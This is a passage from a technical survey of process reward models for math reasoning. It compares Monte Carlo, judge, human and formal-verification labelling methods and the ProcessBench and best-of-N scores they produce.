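
The 7B model beats its own judge by 12.3 points because it finds more errors. On Omni-MATH, the PRM located 55.2% of errors, compared with the judge's 36.6%, though it also raised a few more false alarms. A model that merely copied the judge would not find more errors than the judge did. The Monte Carlo labels may have supplied the extra information, because they draw on the known answers.

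Two results weaken this reply. In the smaller experiment, the PRMs trained on judge labels and on filtered labels both performed well below the judge. The released model outperformed the judge only when the team also used the larger collection of solutions.

A model can also surpass its judge without outside information. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a PRM using a language model's own evaluations instead of step labels. This PRM beat the same kind of model used as a judge by 8 points on GSM8K and by 14 on OlympiadBench. One likely reason is that a judge's mistakes are partly random, and training on many verdicts averages some of them out. A PRM that beats its judge has therefore done more than copy individual verdicts, but not necessarily because of the filter.

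### Training PRMs to write out their checks

Later teams kept the idea of filtering but changed what the PRM produces. Qwen's PRMs return only a score for each step. R-PRM, by She and colleagues at Nanjing University, writes an analysis of the step and then answers yes or no. The team had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each case from PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. This gave 289,000 training examples for a model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

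R-PRM averaged 65.2 on ProcessBench with ten analyses per step. The team then trained it on 269,000 pairs of analyses to prefer the one with the correct verdict in each pair, which raised the score to 70.4. Llama, which wrote R-PRM's training examples, had scored 58.0 as a critic, so R-PRM also surpassed the model it learned from. The filtering here used human labels, so the result supports checking a judge against an independent source but provides little evidence about Monte Carlo labels.

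One of the team's examples shows what a written check can add. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is no longer prime when its digits are reversed. The solution mentions 19 but doesn't test it, and gives 23 as the answer. The correct answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. Qwen's 7B PRM scored the step about 23 at 0.99, since everything the step states about 23 is true. R-PRM's written check of the earlier steps identified the missing test of 19, and R-PRM scored the step at 0.05.

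However, the extra training made R-PRM more likely to judge a solution wrong. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors it located rose from 48.6% to 60.2%, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted fell from 77.3% to 67.8%. Its final score is also below the 73.5 of Qwen's 7B model, which needs only one pass.

*GenPRM* follows Qwen's method more closely. Its team, from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, used Monte Carlo labels and a judge, Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B. The judge analysed each step in words and wrote a short program to check it, then received the program's output. The team discarded any solution where the Monte Carlo labels and the judge disagreed on even one step, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 samples, all from MATH problems.

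GenPRM also computes its Monte Carlo labels differently from Qwen. It divides the completer's success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If a step lowers the rate from 80% to 40%, the ratio is 0.5 and the label is 0, whereas Qwen's rule would almost certainly give it a 1.

The 7B GenPRM scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 when the team averaged eight. The experiments suggest that the written checks account for most of this:

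| Training and use | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Same data, verdicts only | 60.0 |
| Program checks only, eight votes | 69.6 |
| Reasoning in words only, eight votes | 78.8 |
| Both, eight votes | 80.5 |
| Both, one check | 75.2 |
| Both, one check, with Qwen's hard-label rule | 73.2 |

Changing the Monte Carlo rule made only a 2-point difference, compared with 15 points for adding written checks. The small difference would make sense if requiring the judge's agreement had already removed most of the bad labels, but the experiments do not include a run without the filter. GenPRM's score is therefore good evidence for written checks but weaker evidence for consensus filtering.

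In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed far less data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These cover about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. ThinkPRM-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on these checks, scored 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH.

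These scores are not comparable with the 73.5 of Qwen's 7B model because they cover only two of the four collections and appear to measure a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, since random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7. The same base model scored 72.8 and 67.8 without training. Part of the improvement came from fewer unusable outputs, such as endless loops, which fell from 13.3% to 2.3% on OlympiadBench.

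Khalifa and colleagues tested the filter itself by training two small models, one on 65,000 checks that matched the human labels on every step and the other on 128,000 checks that only had to be right about the final answer. When the models guided a search for solutions to MATH problems, the one trained on step-level matches did clearly better with about half as much data. This supports Qwen's broader lesson that agreement about individual steps is a better filter than agreement about outcomes.

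### Judge labels without the filter

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Monte Carlo labels are needed. Its model, ActPRM, is a single-pass PRM like Qwen's 7B model and has the same base, but all its labels come from QwQ-32B acting as a judge. To reduce labelling, the team gave the PRM several scoring heads and sent a solution to the judge only if the heads disagreed or their average score was uncertain. Of about 1.06 million solutions, 563,030 met this condition.

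ActPRM scored 75.0, and a version that started from Qwen's released 7B model scored 76.0. ActPRM's selection rule is almost the opposite of consensus filtering, since it favours cases that are difficult for the PRM, while Qwen's filter removes cases on which the labellers disagree. The two approaches reach similar scores, which suggests that a good enough judge makes the Monte Carlo labels unnecessary.

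Duan and colleagues estimate that producing their labels took 6% as much generated text as producing Qwen's. They estimated Qwen's total from their own data because Qwen did not publish its training set. They also describe the consensus filter as removing 40% of 860,000 solutions, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that about 40% remained. If Qwen labelled 3 million solutions or more for the released models, the reduction in generated text would be larger than Duan and colleagues estimate.

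ActPRM is also relevant to the distillation objection, because its judge scored 81.6 on ProcessBench and the PRM scored 75.0. The table compares each PRM with the model that judged its training solutions or wrote its checks.

| PRM | Judge or writer, with its score | Independent check on the labels | Training samples | PRM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 61.2 | Monte Carlo labels | Not stated | 73.5 |
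| R-PRM 7B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 58.0 | Human labels | 289,000 and 269,000 pairs | 70.4 |
| GenPRM 7B, one check | QwQ-32B, 81.6 | Monte Carlo labels | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| ActPRM 7B | QwQ-32B, 81.6 | None | 563,030 | 75.0 |

The PRMs with weaker teachers outperformed those teachers, while the PRMs with a strong teacher scored below it. An independent check on the labels seems most useful when the teacher is unreliable, as Qwen's was. With a strong teacher, a 7B PRM can reach the mid-seventies through distillation alone.

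In June 2026, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* still used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its main baseline. It also included ThinkPRM as an example of a PRM that writes out its checks.

Consensus filtering may be harder to use with newer completers. *Athena* (2025), a project on PRMs for problems that include images, tried a small reasoning model as the completer and found that more than 98% of steps got the label "correct", because such models often repair earlier mistakes. With such a completer, the filter would discard most of the solutions in which the judge found an error, leaving the PRM few mistakes to learn from.

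## Later attempts to repair or replace Monte Carlo labels

Qwen's experiments showed that PRMs trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels are poor at finding errors. They did not show whether the method itself is at fault or the labels only need cleaning. Qwen cleaned the labels with consensus filtering, which requires a large judge model. Other teams have tried to clean them without such a model, and some have stopped using sampled continuations altogether.

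### Measuring the noise

In September 2025, *SCAN*, from Soochow University and Tencent, measured the labelling errors directly. It used four small Llama and Qwen models as completers to label the solutions in ProcessBench, with eight continuations per step. It then compared the first step from which every continuation failed with the first error that human experts had marked.

The two disagreed on 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the completer and on 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary training set, because 2,000 of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions are to olympiad-level problems.

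The team related these labeling errors to the completer's "self-confidence" on a problem, meaning the share of its own attempts, starting from the bare problem, that reach the right answer. Labels that placed the mistake too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved, where it fails even when continuing from correct steps. With the stronger Qwen model as completer, labels that placed the mistake too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake and still finish correctly. With Llama, these late labels were spread more evenly.

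Overall, the labels were most accurate on problems that the completer usually solved. Misplaced error labels on these problems were mostly shortly after the true error.

### How SCAN cleans the labels

*SCAN* turns these findings into a procedure with three parts.

The first is selection, which starts with a model writing 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. These also give a good estimate of the model's success rate, and the team keeps only problems on which this rate is high enough. It accepts solutions with the right answer as correct throughout, without sampling any continuations, and labels step by step only the solutions with a wrong answer. The team estimates that the whole process uses 6% of the compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling.

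The second part is a tolerance window. Because the labels tend to place the error slightly late, the steps just before the apparent error are suspect, and they get soft labels instead of a 1. The third part, reweighting, divides those soft labels by the completer's success rate on the problem. Let $c_t$ be the share of continuations from step $t$ that succeed, $e$ the first step from which none succeed, and $SC(x)$ the success rate on problem $x$. The label for each step up to $e$ is

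$$\hat y_t=\begin{cases}\min\big(c_t/SC(x),\,1\big) & \text{if } e-t\le d\\ \mathbb{1}[c_t>0] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the width of the window. The team uses $d=2$.

Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time. It writes eight continuations from each of the five steps of a wrong solution, and seven, six, five, two and none of them succeed, so the apparent error is step 5. Steps 1 and 2 lie outside the window and get the label 1. Step 3 gets 0.625/0.8, or 0.78, and step 4 gets 0.25/0.8, or 0.31. If the real mistake was in step 4 and the completer repaired it in two continuations, an ordinary hard label for that step would be 1, while the new label is much closer to 0.

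The division also makes labels from different completers comparable. A weaker model that solves the problem 40% of the time, and succeeds half as often as the stronger model from every step, would produce the same labels on average. *GenPRM* uses a similar ratio but divides by the success rate before the step.

### What the cleaning achieved

The *SCAN* team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on two sets built from problems in the MATH training set. For the smaller set, a 1.5B model wrote and labelled 101,000 solutions. The larger set adds about 96,000 from a 7B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model, for a total of 197,000. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of errors located, and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions accepted.

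| Training set | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCAN*, 101,000 | 67.1 / 81.9 | 55.6 / 69.5 | 44.9 / 45.4 | 41.6 / 52.7 | 56.8 |
| *SCAN*, 197,000 | 72.9 / 90.7 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 37.8 / 53.1 | 59.1 |
| PRM800K, human labels | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |

Qwen had trained the same base model on more than 3 million solutions with raw Monte Carlo labels and reached 40.2. SCAN did much better with a small fraction of the data and a weaker completer, which suggests that using the labels raw caused much of the trouble. However, the problems and solutions also differed.

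The larger SCAN model beats the model trained on PRM800K's human labels by 12.7 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, but loses by 4.8 on OlympiadBench and ties on Omni-MATH. It also rejects more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, as did the three PRMs that Qwen trained on its own raw Monte Carlo labels. Leaving out problems that the completer rarely solves may contribute to this. It removes many false-negative labels, but also most examples of correct work on hard problems. PRM800K, by contrast, contains many correct steps from solutions that later went wrong.

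On ProcessBench, cleaning lowered the share of mislabelled solutions from 51.8% to 29.4% for the 7B Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the 8B Llama completer. Part of the drop presumably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than from labelling the same problems better.

The team concedes that the method cannot detect flawed reasoning in solutions with the right answer. In a small check of 60 solutions, the PRM identified 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstood concepts.

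The SCAN team also combined its labels with consensus filtering, using QwQ-32B as the judge. With 100,000 samples, filtering raw Monte Carlo labels gave 52.5 and filtering the cleaned labels gave 60.8, so cleaning still helped when a strong judge was available. The filtered raw labels also did worse than SCAN's labels with no judge. Qwen's released 7B model remains far ahead at 73.5, but its training set was probably more than ten times as large.

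Another team had much less success with SCAN's tolerance window and reweighting. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the existing Math-Shepherd solutions, with an older 7B model, MetaMath-Llemma, as the completer. The resulting PRM scored 29.1, against 27.8 with the original labels. This suggests that most of SCAN's gain came from its fresh solutions, better completers and choice of problems, and relatively little from the label formula.

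### Letting the PRM revise its own labels

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues addressed the same problem with a method whose first stage discounts continuations that explicitly correct the step in question. This stage raised a PRM's score from 30.4 to 44.3, but the labels improved less than that gain suggests. With the completer the team used for its training data, agreement with human labels on PRM800K rose only from 66.5% to 69.3% of steps. A 14B judge was not consistently better than the 7B one.

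The second stage is meant for the false negatives that remain. When every continuation from a step fails, a judge has nothing to point to that would prove the step correct. Xie and colleagues therefore use the PRM. After a first round of training, it scores all the training steps again. If its score $r_t$ differs from the label $y_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score becomes the new label:

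$$y_t^{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } |r_t-y_t|>\delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The team then retrains the PRM and repeats the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. In the first round, a step labeled 0 is relabeled 0.75 if the PRM scores it 0.75, but keeps its label if the PRM scores it 0.2.

This works only if the PRM is right more often than the label when the two disagree. That assumption is reasonable early in training, because a network often learns the common pattern in noisy data before it memorises the exceptions. It is riskier at a threshold of 0.1, where even a modest disagreement replaces the label with the model's prediction.

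The second stage raised the average from 44.3 to 57.4 with the same 128,000 solutions. It was meant to stop the PRM from treating correct steps as errors. If that had been the main source of the gain, the PRM should have accepted more error-free solutions, but acceptance improved noticeably only on Omni-MATH, from 55.7% to 61.9%. On OlympiadBench, the share it accepted stayed almost the same, at 60.5% compared with 61.2%, while the share of errors it located rose from 22.5% to 35.8%.

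The scores also kept rising with more data, from 57.2 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 44.6 to 64.6 on MATH as the training set grew from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions. Scores with raw Monte Carlo labels had levelled off in Qwen's experiments. Xie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between their model and Qwen's released model to data size, but nobody has tested their method on millions of solutions.

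### Labels from answer probabilities

A completer must generate thousands of tokens to show whether it can finish a solution. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, April 2026) presents a method called CPMI, which instead measures how a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer.

For a problem $x$ with right answer $A$, they collect $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$, mostly from the model's own failed attempts. The raw label of step $s_i$ is

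$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid x,s_i)}{p(A\mid x)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid x,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid x)}$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information between the step and the right answer, which is positive if the step makes that answer more likely. The second term subtracts the average change for the wrong answers. The team uses four wrong answers, averages over four wordings of the prompt and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1.

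In the flamingo problem, the right answer is 24 and the faulty solution ends in 30. Suppose the step that double-counts the repainted birds lowers the model's probability of 24 from 0.20 to 0.10 and raises its probability of 30 from 0.10 to 0.40. With 30 as the only wrong answer, the step's label before rescaling is $\log 0.5-\log 4$, or about −2.1. A correct count that doubled the probability of 24 and halved the probability of 30 would get a label of about +1.4.

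In the team's ablation, a PRM trained on both terms scored 39.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 15.5 for one trained on the first term alone and 24.7 for one trained on the second alone.

The main comparison is well controlled. Lee and colleagues used the same 8B model to label the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in several ways, then trained the same 4B base model on each set of labels.

| Labels | Average F1 | Labelling time | Generated tokens |
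|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, eight continuations | 27.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Monte Carlo plus progress | 36.6 | 117% | 238% |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 16% | 2% |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, CPMI afterwards | 36.8 | 30% | 18% |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, random afterwards | 18.7 | – | – |

CPMI beat the ordinary Monte Carlo labels and took 84% less time. The merged version uses continuations for the first step because answer probabilities are unreliable that early in a solution. The random control shows that the first-step labels alone do not explain the merged version's score.

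The second row is also relevant to whether the problem lies in Monte Carlo estimates themselves or only in using them raw. Its labels follow Setlur and colleagues in adding the change in a prover's success rate to the usual soft label. They raised the score by 8.9 points, although they still come entirely from sampled continuations, with two models generating them instead of one.

Most of CPMI's advantage comes from GSM8K, where it scored 49.4 against 35.2 for Monte Carlo labels. On MATH, the scores were nearly equal (39.6 and 38.8). The Monte Carlo score on GSM8K is unusually low. Qwen's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd reached 62.5 there, though with a larger and more specialised base model. The team chose the best cut-off for each collection separately, which raises every score in the table. CPMI's average is 34.6 in this comparison but 39.5 in the ablation, so differences of a few points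 between variants mean little.

CPMI avoids most of the computation needed for sampling, but like other measures of progress, it would give a high label to an invalid argument that makes the right answer more likely.

### Learning from final answers

The survey by Zheng and colleagues groups methods that need no step-level labels under the name "implicit PRMs". In a narrower sense, the term refers to a construction from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). Its developers train an outcome reward model whose score for a solution $y$ is the log-ratio between the probabilities that two language models assign to it. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the other is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its parts, so the total splits into step scores:

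$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_t\mid x,s_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t\mid x,s_{1:t-1})}$$

A step's score, scaled by the constant $\beta$, is positive if training has made the step more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further gain, possibly because outcomes already contained the same information or because the labels were too noisy to help.

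The first version of EurusPRM, a released implicit PRM, scored 31.2 on ProcessBench. It accepted only 42.0% of the error-free solutions in GSM8K and 19.8% of those in OlympiadBench. Jia and colleagues trained their own implicit PRM on Math-Shepherd and got a similar score of 32.5. They attribute the weakness to summing over steps, which gives every step in a solution the same training signal, regardless of which one caused the failure. The implicit PRM in Nikulkov's comparison did better, scoring 43.2.

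*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an even simpler rule, which labels every step correct if the final answer is right and wrong if it is not. This is in effect a Monte Carlo label that uses the rest of the solution as its single continuation. On average it again equals the step's value, but for the model that wrote the solution. Correct steps at the start of a failed solution are labeled wrong.

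To absorb this noise, the PRM predicts three probabilities for each step, which add up to 1: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer for uncertain cases ($p^b$). The loss for a step labelled wrong is

$$-\log\big(p^w+b\,p^b\big)$$

where $b$ is 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. For a step labelled right, $p^r$ takes the place of $p^w$. Suppose the PRM assigns 0.2 to right, 0.3 to wrong and 0.5 to the buffer, and the label is "wrong". Half the time the buffer counts and the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. Otherwise it is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. The buffer therefore softens the penalty for disagreeing with a doubtful label. If it always counted, the PRM could avoid any penalty by calling every step uncertain. The last step has no buffer and counts three times as much as the others, because its label is the most reliable.

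FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench with Math-Shepherd data, compared with 28.9 for Qwen's PRM with the same base model and Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. But the result looks fragile. With 20% of the data, giving the last step a weight of 3 produced 49.1, while weights of 1 and 5 produced 34.3 and 35.9. Training on 40% of the data gave 41.7, worse than training on 20%. Sun and colleagues compared these weights on ProcessBench itself, along with the cut-off for an error, which worked best at 0.9, so a fresh test would probably give a lower score.

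Jia and colleagues' method, from June 2026, assumes that one bad step makes a whole solution wrong. Their PRM estimates, for each partial solution, the probability $p_t$ that it contains an error. A pooling rule combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares only that prediction with whether the final answer is correct. Researchers also use this approach, called multiple instance learning, to find tumours in tissue images when they know only whether the patient is ill.

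The obvious pooling rule is the maximum, since a solution is wrong if any part is wrong. When the team tried it, the PRM soon turned into an ORM. It gave scores near zero until the last step, because the last partial solution is the whole solution and is enough to predict the outcome. The team therefore uses a weighted average in which suspicious steps count more:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{n}w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

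A lower temperature $\alpha$ gives the highest estimates more weight. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.48 and the maximum is 0.9. The rule gives 0.61 at a temperature of 1 and 0.85 at 0.2. Every step keeps some weight, so the rule still penalizes a PRM that reacts only at the end of a wrong solution.

Jia and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the true labels are the only minimum of the expected loss. The proof assumes that correct partial solutions do not appear overwhelmingly in wrong solutions and that a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. The result applies to the best possible PRM, not the one that training reaches.

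With the final answers from Math-Shepherd, the method scored 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels with the same solutions and base model. It accepted 86.1% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located only 15.4% of the errors.

It did much better in a second experiment. The team took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and reduced the human labels to one verdict per solution on whether it contained any error. A 4B model trained on these verdicts scored 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on the full step labels. So a PRM can learn to locate errors almost as well from reliable verdicts on whole solutions as from step labels. This would save human labellers little work, since they still have to read each solution until they find an error or reach the end.

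The experiment also helps explain the weak results with Math-Shepherd. When the team replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones and still labelled them correct, the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Right answers reached by flawed reasoning therefore explain little of the gap between 64.3 and the 40.2 obtained with Math-Shepherd. Differences in base model and temperature may explain some of it, but the solutions in Math-Shepherd are probably also less useful for training.

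### Labels from proof tools

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid noisy labels by using problems whose solutions can be written in a formal language. Their method, FoVer, has language models write these solutions and a program check each step. Z3, an automated solver, checks logic puzzles, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks proofs about school-level word problems.

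In one of their examples, the task is to prove C from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. Step 1 derives B from the first premise and A, which is valid. Step 2 derives C from B and the first premise. C is true, but it follows from B and the second premise, not the first. The solver looks for a case in which B and the first premise hold but C does not. It finds one, so the step gets the label "wrong". Continuations from this step would nearly always reach the right conclusion, so a Monte Carlo label would be 1.

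The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues report results on ProcessBench as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training raised AUROC from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores also improved on the olympiad collections, although the training problems were much easier and in a different language. AUROC requires no cut-off and measures how well steps are ranked on average, while under F1 a single false alarm can make the prediction for a whole solution count as incorrect. An AUROC of 85.8% therefore cannot be compared with an F1 of 73.5.

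### The scores side by side

The fifth column gives the score of a PRM trained from the same base model on uncleaned Monte Carlo labels, if the team trained or cited one.

| Method | Base model | Source of labels | Training data | Monte Carlo baseline | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCAN*, smaller set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Cleaned Monte Carlo | 101,000 solutions | 28.9 | 56.8 |
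| *SCAN*, larger set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Cleaned Monte Carlo | 197,000 solutions | 28.9 | 59.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, both stages | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Monte Carlo, revised by a 7B judge and the PRM | 128,000 solutions | 30.4 | 57.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, merged | Qwen3-4B-Base | Answer probabilities and Monte Carlo | 80,000 solutions | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| EurusPRM, first version | 7B-scale model | Final answers | 463,000 samples | – | 31.2 |
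| FreePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Final answers | Math-Shepherd, 445,000 solutions | 28.9 | 53.0 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Final answers | Math-Shepherd, 445,000 solutions | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| Jia and colleagues, PRM800K | Qwen3-4B | Human verdicts on whole solutions | 30,000 solutions | – | 64.3 |
| FoVer | Qwen2.5-7B | Proof tools | 40,000 steps | – | AUROC only |
| Qwen's PRM800K baseline | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human step labels | 264,000 samples | 28.9 | 56.5 |
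| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Monte Carlo and judge | Not stated | 40.2 | 73.5 |

Some baselines are stricter than others. Xie et al., Lee et al. and Jia et al. each trained their baseline on the same solutions as their new method, so their gains of 27.0, 9.1 and 12.4 points come mostly from the labels and the training. SCAN's baseline of 28.9 is Qwen's result with Math-Shepherd, which has different solutions and completers. The SCAN team also tuned its window on ProcessBench, as the FreePRM team did with its last-step weight and Jia et al. did with their temperature, though Jia et al. used only the MATH collection.

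The 27-point gain on fixed solutions is the best evidence that much of the damage comes from using Monte Carlo labels as they are. However, no method in the table that starts from these labels has reached 60 without a large judge. The two that came closest still reject many correct solutions to hard problems. On OlympiadBench, SCAN's larger model accepts 47.8% of correct solutions and Xie and colleagues' model accepts 60.5%, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human step labels.

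## Best-of-N tests and what they reward

Best-of-N tests measure whether the solution a PRM scores highest has the right final answer. Developers relied mainly on these tests until the end of 2024. A PRM can rank differently on ProcessBench, which measures whether it finds errors. In Qwen's comparison of label sources, the two tests ranked the sources in opposite order.

### Skywork's model card

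Skywork reported only best-of-N results when it released its PRMs. Three policy models generated 64 solutions to each problem in seven mathematics sets, two of them in Chinese. The team averaged the step scores of each solution and checked the final answer of the solution with the highest average. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven sets.

| Method | Skywork o1 Open 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
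|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 58.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| Majority vote | 62.9 | 60.2 | 45.1 |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8B | 60.1 | 58.8 | 38.0 |
| OpenR PRM, 7B | 62.9 | 57.6 | 42.1 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 63.9 | 60.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 67.3 | 61.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | 68.6 | 63.4 | 56.5 |

Skywork's 7B PRM beat majority vote by 4.4, 1.4 and 5.1 points, and it also beat both PRMs from other teams. Qwen's ORM, which has about ten times as many parameters, did better, especially on solutions from Llama. The smallest of these leads means little, because two of the seven test sets are short American competitions. One problem on the 30-problem 2024 AIME changes the overall average by about half a point.

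Averaging the step scores is also lenient, because a high average does not require every step to be sound.

On programming tasks, best-of-64 with the 7B PRM improved on a single solution in most cases. With Skywork's own chat model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 26.0% to 31.3%, but on HumanEval it fell from 82.9% to 81.1%.

The model card does not explain how the team labelled the steps, and it lists step-level evaluation as future work. Later papers add little detail. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math models generated Skywork's training data, but it does not describe the labels. A table of PRMs in *SCAN* (September 2025) leaves Skywork's labelling method and number of samples blank.

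### The reversed ranking

Zhang and colleagues ran a best-of-8 test on the PRMs from their comparison of label sources. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets, and each PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. One set, Minerva Math, contains 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science. The last two columns show it separately from the other six.

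| Source of the labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, all seven sets | Minerva Math | Other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 64.3 | 36.8 | 68.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 40.1 | 65.9 | 41.9 | 70.0 |
| Judge, Qwen | 46.5 | 65.3 | 39.0 | 69.7 |
| Human, PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9 | 37.1 | 69.6 |
| Majority vote | – | 66.2 | 41.2 | 70.4 |

Leaving Math-Shepherd aside, the PRMs rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 from their order on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on human labels, which was the best at finding errors, ranks last on best-of-8, and the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels ranks first. None of the four PRMs beats majority vote.

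Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-N is scored. Policy models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, and best-of-N counts these solutions as successes. A PRM that gives a flawed solution a high score is therefore not penalized, while a strict PRM may give it a low score and pick one with a wrong answer instead.

Suppose seven of eight solutions to the flamingo problem end in 30 and one reaches the correct 24 through two mistakes that cancel out. A strict PRM gives all eight low scores, so its choice is close to random and will usually be 30. A PRM that in effect predicts the final answer picks 24 and gets credit. But if one more solution reached 24 by valid steps, the strict PRM would pick that one and also get credit. A PRM therefore loses points for being strict only when every candidate with the right answer used flawed reasoning.

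How often that happens depends on the problem. In ProcessBench's sample from Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions with right answers contain an error. At that rate, if only one of a problem's eight solutions has the right answer, there is a 50% chance that none of them is sound. With four right answers, the chance is about 6%, or somewhat more if solutions to the same problem tend to share mistakes. On grade-school problems, the chance is close to zero. If this explanation is correct, strict PRMs should lose the most on hard problems.

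### How solid the reversal is

The results do not follow that pattern. On OlympiadBench, where solutions with right answers often contain errors, the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.0 and the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels scored 43.6. About two-thirds of the Monte Carlo model's 1.0-point overall lead comes from Minerva Math, where it picked 114 right answers and the human-label model picked 101. The human labels come from PRM800K, which contains only competition-style mathematics, so the model trained on them may simply be worse at science questions.

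Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, but their first attempt shows how much best-of-8 scores can vary. The PRMs trained on hard and soft Monte Carlo labels had the same ProcessBench average, 40.2, but scored 65.5 and 64.4 in best-of-8. That 1.1-point difference is larger than the best-of-8 gap between human and Monte Carlo labels.

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd is another problem for the explanation, because it shows that tolerance isn't enough to do well in best-of-N. It was the most tolerant of the PRMs the team checked for this, but it came last on both tests. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, it located an average of 3.8% of the errors, while the human-label PRM located 38.2%.

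The ranking also depends on how the tester combines the step scores.

| PRM's training labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Human, PRM800K | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |

The human-label PRM wins under the first two rules and loses under the last. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do best with the last step's score, while those trained on judge or human labels do better with the product or the minimum. They argue that a Monte Carlo score already predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The last prediction covers the whole solution, so multiplying it by the earlier ones counts much of the same information more than once. Their main comparison used the product for every PRM, so it did not show the Monte Carlo models' best results.

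Testers still combine step scores in different ways. In their best-of-64 tests on MATH, Jia and colleagues used the product for some PRMs and the minimum for others, following the paper that introduced each PRM.

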